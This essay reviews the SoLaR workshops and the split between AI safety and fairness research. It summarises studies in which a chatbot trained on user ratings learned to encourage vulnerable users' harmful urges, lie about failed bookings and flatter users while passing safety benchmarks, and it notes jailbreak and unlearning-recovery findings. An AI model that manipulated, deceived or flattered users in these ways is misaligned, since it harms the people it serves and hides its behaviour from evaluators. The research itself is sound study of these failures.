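Companies have good reasons to train models on user ratings. The ratings are free, while paid annotators are expensive, and the resulting model should suit customers better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the longer version of the workshop paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training also teaches a model to manipulate people. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method from a team led by Kawin Ethayarajh, another 2023 organizer.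 Unlike ordinary RLHF, this method needs no comparisons and can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. The model held conversations with simulated users, training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model.

The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and wrote four kinds of situation:

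| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user confides a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To lie that the booking went through, or talk the user out of it |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
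| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. But these simulated users were very easy to please, and most real people discussing an addiction would presumably prefer good advice to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first situation with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful answers. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

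Here the model adapted to each user, and the minority was worse off for it, although such adaptation might seem an obvious remedy for the majority rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues had found in RLHF. Personalization helps people only if their ratings reflect their interests, and the users most likely to approve of bad advice may be the ones it harms most.

Ordinary safety tests mostly missed the problem. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. This is unsurprising, because the test questions did not come from anyone who resembled the vulnerable users. To find the behavior, an auditor would have to know whom to imitate, and Williams and colleagues think that in practice only the developer would know, because it has the training conversations.

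The two remedies they tried were also disappointing. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, even as 75% of the total, raised the model's benchmark scores but hardly improved its behavior. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking situation this stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customers may never suspect this kind of nudge, although they will eventually discover a false booking.

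The study's weakest point is that it had no real users. One language model played the users, and another learned to exploit them. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario was unrealistic. They argue that deploying such a chatbot repeatedly would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and that their argument holds even if only a small fraction of real people are bad at rating answers. They also found the same tendency in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

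Better evidence on the basic mechanism came by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its routine tests before release had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The episode does not confirm that a commercial model would learn to single out vulnerable users, because OpenAI described flattery of users in general.

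### Languages, fairness and evaluation

The best paper of 2023 had used neglected languages to jailbreak GPT-4. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) examined this problem in the context of European law. They tested five leading models in all 24 official EU languages to see how a model's vulnerability to such jailbreaks relates to the resources available for a language, such as digital text. They then proposed measures that would fit the EU's existing institutions, including mandatory assessments of models' capabilities and vulnerabilities in different languages, surveys of public opinion, and state support for multilingual AI.

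State support would make models fairer to speakers of Maltese or Irish, but on its own it could make the safety problem worse. A model that barely knows a language gives everyone poor answers, including attackers, and its harmful answers become more useful once it is fluent. The mandatory assessments are therefore the more important half of the proposal.

Developers have not solved the problem since. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, reported in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum also considers it unclear whether safeguards fail outside English because of the model, the filters around it, or both. Without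 knowing the cause, a regulator can require a test but can't specify what the developer should repair.

The last talk of the day was the only spotlight with fairness in its title. Song Wang and colleagues looked at how to choose demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt that the model imitates. If all the successful applicants in the examples are men, a model may learn that pattern along with the format. Choosing better examples requires no retraining, so even an organization that only rents access to a model can do it. But this changes the model's behavior in one application and leaves the underlying bias unchanged.

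Blair Yang and colleagues proposed "report cards", written summaries of how a model behaves on a particular skill or topic. A summary can show a hospital which questions a model gets wrong, unlike a benchmark score of 80%. Because summaries can also be vague or mistaken, the team judged the cards by how well they distinguish one model from another, how accurately they describe each model, and how clear they are to people. Report cards would probably not have revealed the behavior of the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users, unless the test had included those users' questions.

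The remaining two spotlights were about security. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported failing to find images that reliably jailbreak one model after another. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that most of the dangerous abilities that unlearning supposedly removes from a model can still be recovered. Javier Rando, one of the colleagues, labels the paper "Best Technical Paper @ SoLaR" on his homepage, *AI Safety and Security*. Neither NeurIPS nor the workshop's program lists a matching prize for the sociotechnical track, though the award's name suggests there was one. In January 2025, Krueger and Robert Kirk joined Barez, Fu and colleagues in arguing, in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, that unlearning cannot be a comprehensive answer to AI safety.

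### Reliance drills

In one poster, Rosco Hunter, Richard Moulange, Jamie Bernardi and Merlin Stein proposed "reliance drills", which test whether people notice mistakes in advice from an AI system. An organization puts a deliberate error into the advice and sees who catches it, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails.

Safety researchers often count on a human supervisor as the last protection against a misbehaving system, and FATE researchers have long worried about officials who approve whatever a program recommends. A person offers little protection if they have stopped checking, and a drill is an easy way to find out whether they have. It is riskier than a fake email, though. In a hospital, someone has to be ready to step in before a doctor acts on the planted mistake. Staff who know a drill is coming may check more carefully than usual, so it works best when they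 don't know the date.

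## The 2025 edition and the evidence on whether the communities met

The third SoLaR took place in Montreal on 10 October 2025, the last day of COLM. SoLaR's home page doesn't list the organizers, so it is unclear how many of the 2024 team stayed. Its description of the workshop repeats the 2023 text almost word for word and leaves out the 2024 goal of collaboration between the AI safety and FATE communities. The organizers thus stated that goal in only one of the three years, although the topics they invited hardly changed.

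The organizers redrew the two tracks in 2025. The machine learning track covered mathematical, algorithmic and computational papers. The sociotechnical track still covered philosophy and policy, but now also included empirical work outside the usual methods of machine learning, such as research with human participants. Under the 2024 rule, an experiment on chatbot users would probably have gone to technical reviewers because it is quantitative, though they may know little about recruiting participants. But SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) still described a "technical track" for quantitative work, so it was unclear where such an experiment belonged.

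The home page lists three invited speakers, down from six in 2023 and five in 2024, and no panel. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on "Safety and Ethics of Agentic LLMs in Health Domains", about models that carry out tasks in medicine as well as answering questions. The page gives no title for Golnoosh Farnadi's talk. David Duvenaud's talk was titled "Alignment is Not Enough: Anticipating Post-AGI Power-Seeking by Institutions and States". Safety researchers usually worry about power-seeking by AI systems, whereas the institutions and states in Duvenaud's title are closer to what FATE researchers study. Earlier in 2025, Duvenaud, Krueger and others argued in "Gradual Disempowerment" that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state as institutions come to need them less, without any AI system rebelling.

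SoLaR's *Accepted Papers* has 25 entries, about a third as many as in 2024. In one of them, "The Alignment Game", Ali Falahati and colleagues study what happens when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. The choice of which outputs to keep gradually shapes the model's values. The paper describes this as a game in which the model's owner and the public both filter the outputs in each round, and the remaining outputs go back into the training data. Falahati and colleagues prove that no process based on the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula in preference learning, can be stable, preserve diversity and match the values of both players at once. The paper uses the tools of alignment research to address the FATE question of whose objective counts. But it treats the public as a single player, which hides the disagreements among annotators that were a concern at the first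 SoLaR.

### A similar workshop, and 2026

Seven weeks later, on 30 November 2025, a separate workshop with a similar name, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM), met in Mexico City as part of NeurIPS. ResponsibleFM (2025) lists 14 organizers, none of whom had organized SoLaR in 2023 or 2024. The two events had some people in common. At ResponsibleFM, Yejin Choi was an adviser, and Diyi Yang and Yoshua Bengio, who had both appeared at SoLaR, gave keynotes. Both programs included a paper comparing what trainee doctors and language models consider relevant in a medical question.

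There may be no SoLaR in 2026. It is not among the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for this December. COLM (2026) scheduled workshops for 9 October, but it is unclear whether SoLaR was among them. NeurIPS accepted fewer than a quarter of proposals, and SoLaR's organizers may not have submitted one, so its absence there doesn't mean that interest has faded. NeurIPS also now limits a workshop to eight organizers. SoLaR had twelve in both of its NeurIPS years, which made it easier to include people from several fields.

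### What the papers were about

The lists of accepted papers give some idea of who took part. NeurIPS listed 60 papers for 2023, with abstracts, and 71 for 2024, by title only. The table below is a rough count, with each paper counted once under the main problem it addresses. The first row includes jailbreaks, unlearning, false answers and tests of what models can do. "Law and governance" means rules for AI, so a paper on whether a model can reason like a judge falls under "other".

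| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, robustness and interpretability | 33 (55%) | 34 (48%) | 12 (48%) |
| Bias, fairness and culture | 11 (18%) | 12 (17%) | 3 (12%) |
| Privacy and provenance | 8 (13%) | 5 (7%) | 1 (4%) |
| Law and governance | 4 (7%) | 6 (8%) | 0 |
| Other | 4 (7%) | 14 (20%) | 9 (36%) |

Another reader would classify a few papers differently in each year, especially in 2024, where a title can mislead. The 2023 paper on jailbreaking GPT-4 through neglected languages is in the first row but could as easily be in the second. The first row also covers more than the AI safety community's work, because many people study false answers without any interest in catastrophic risk. Still, it has about three times as many papers as the second row in both NeurIPS years and four times as many in 2025, and no plausible re-sorting would make the second row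 larger. The lack of governance papers in 2025 is harder to interpret with only 25 papers, though it is a poor result for a workshop that kept a track open for policy.

Most of these papers shared a workshop but did not connect the two communities' concerns. For example, the 2023 workshop included a study of how a model counts through the days of the week and a dataset of biased Korean comments, and neither depended on the other. A stricter count includes only papers whose argument depends on both a safety problem and a question about who is harmed or whose values prevail. About five of the 60 papers in 2023 qualify, including the jailbreak paper and the study of unlearning and fairness, as do about four of the 25 in 2025. In one of those four, Yubin Ge and colleagues gave models requests that misused social science studies as evidence that stereotypes are beneficial. The models' answers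 became markedly more biased and toxic, and the models could also be led to invent scientific arguments for prejudice. The paper qualifies because it combines an attack of the kind safety researchers study with a harm that FATE researchers study. Titles alone don't give enough information for a similar count of 2024, but the study of chatbots that learned to target vulnerable users and the proposal for reliance drills would both qualify.

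Technical and policy researchers did write papers together. In 2024 Weiwei Pan and Siddharth Swaroop, who also had a poster on testing models for bias, co-wrote two papers on liability for AI agents with Connor Dunlop, Julia Smakman and Lisa Soder. Dunlop and Soder also had posters on government monitoring and on standards for evaluating AI. The five must have begun working together before they submitted the papers, so the workshop showed their collaboration to others but didn't start it.

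### People who came back

Several people returned in a different role. Choi was a speaker in 2023, an organizer in 2024 and a co-author of an accepted paper on privacy in 2025. Hannah Rose Kirk went from author to invited speaker, and Jakob Foerster went from organizer to moderator of the AGI panel. Laura Ruis, another 2023 organizer, returned in 2024 as co-author of a paper on using language models to rank the prestige of occupations. Swanand Kadhe, who had studied unlearning and fairness for the first workshop, returned to the second with a paper on stopping users from telling chatbots too much about themselves.

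The workshop had a core of people who thought it worth returning to, and the organizers recruited from among its speakers. This is weak evidence that anyone crossed from one community to the other, because Choi and Kirk were already working on values and disagreement when they first took part, and Foerster moderated a panel on a subject that a safety audience would have discussed anyway.

A paper by two people who met at a poster there would be better evidence. No published source counts such papers, or records how many people from each community attended or whether anyone changed research topic afterwards. Even a list of new co-authorships would be hard to interpret, because people who choose a workshop like this are more likely than others to collaborate across fields anyway. A fair test would compare researchers whose papers the workshop accepted with similar researchers whose papers it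 rejected.

### The divide in the wider field

Studies of the whole field can show whether the two communities remained apart while SoLaR was running. Roytburg and Miller searched more than 100,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that didn't belong. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers with keywords from both as mixed. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

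Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. That is far above the roughly 50% expected if the network's 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors chose partners without regard to community. But the published percentages (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) are exactly consistent with each other only if the calculation leaves out the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The result therefore describes only people who have worked on one side. Counting every author with both kinds of keyword as a link between the communities would overstate how many there are, since a single stray keyword is enough to make a paper mixed.

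Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, because any network of co-authors relies heavily on its most prolific members. Their test of the distance between the fields is more convincing. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

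In Roytburg and Miller's data, 9.5% of papers were mixed. By the stricter count, nine out of 85 SoLaR papers from 2023 and 2025 were mixed, or about 11%. The two methods differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign that SoLaR attracted joint work at a much higher rate than the big conferences. The workshop could not have directly affected Roytburg and Miller's figures, because they included only workshops with formal proceedings. A SoLaR paper would enter their data only if its authors later published it elsewhere.

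A newer study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society), used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and 2025 was the first year with more safety papers than ethics papers. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The share among safety papers was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25. If the communities had been converging during SoLaR's three years, this share should have risen noticeably.

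The definitions explain part of the contrast. Silva uses a narrow meaning of safety, taken from the policies of leading AI developers, and normally counts social bias in language models as ethics. A safety paper that deals with bias is therefore likely to be classified as ethics. An abstract may also omit a harm that the paper discusses. Both studies also rely on language models to classify papers. Farnadi and colleagues questioned this practice at the 2025 workshop, arguing that researchers had adopted language models as judges faster than they had tested them. Silva checked the labels with a second model, which agreed with the first on 85% of the labels for social harm. When the two models disagreed on any label, a human reader sided with the first model 73% of the time. Errors of that size could change the 11.3% figure somewhat, but they could hardly explain the gap between it and 77.8%.

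Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic literature review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety covers much more than existential risk and continues older work on the safety of technology. A FATE researcher could collaborate on most of this work without accepting the 2023 extinction statement, so the public quarrel over extinction can't fully explain the separation. The methods also differ, with 1.1% of safety papers using studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers.

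Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks and workshops, with reviewers from both communities judging the same papers. SoLaR held a joint workshop but kept separate groups of reviewers. Assigning each borderline paper one reviewer from each group would have made some specialists read the other community's work closely.

### Can one side absorb the other?

Some FATE researchers have a reason to be wary of sharing a venue. The day before SoLaR, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic gave a talk at COLM about the harms of language models, from flattery to extinction. Carlini argued that progress on any one of these risks helps with the others and asked the audience to be willing to change their minds. *Imagining Dystopias*, a response from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), objects that his argument treats the two sides as equally funded and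 supported. It argues that billionaires who profit from language models fund work on existential risk, while US government cuts fall mainly on the universities and civil society groups that do sociotechnical research. It welcomes a $500 million, five-year program from ten foundations as a partial remedy.

If the partners in a collaboration are unequal, the stronger can absorb the weaker. A researcher who wants a hearing, or a job, learns to describe discrimination as another alignment failure to fix in training, and stops asking whether a company should sell the product. The audience also matters. CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!* (2025) describes a COLM talk at which the speaker asked who thought AI would not replace all the important economic parts of society. Only the writer raised a hand. This is one anecdote, but it suggests how isolated a dissenter can be at a conference about building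 language models.

The reply is that the weaker side has more to gain from being heard, and that SoLaR took nothing away from FAccT or AIES. Silva's data also show little absorption so far. Ethics kept its share of accepted papers while safety grew, and only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro regard this as a failure of the safety field, and they may be right, but it is the opposite of one agenda absorbing the other. The worry about jobs and money is harder to answer, because paper counts can't show which projects researchers gave up for lack of funding.

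Carlini's claim that the risks can be reduced together is too strong as a general rule. Kadhe's unlearning study at the first SoLaR is one counterexample. Silva and Oduro point to six papers that found that detoxification, hate-speech filters and alignment training harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. All six presented the harm as an ethics problem, although safety measures had caused it. Such conflicts give the two communities a practical reason to meet, since people who build filters need to hear from people who study whose speech those filters suppress.
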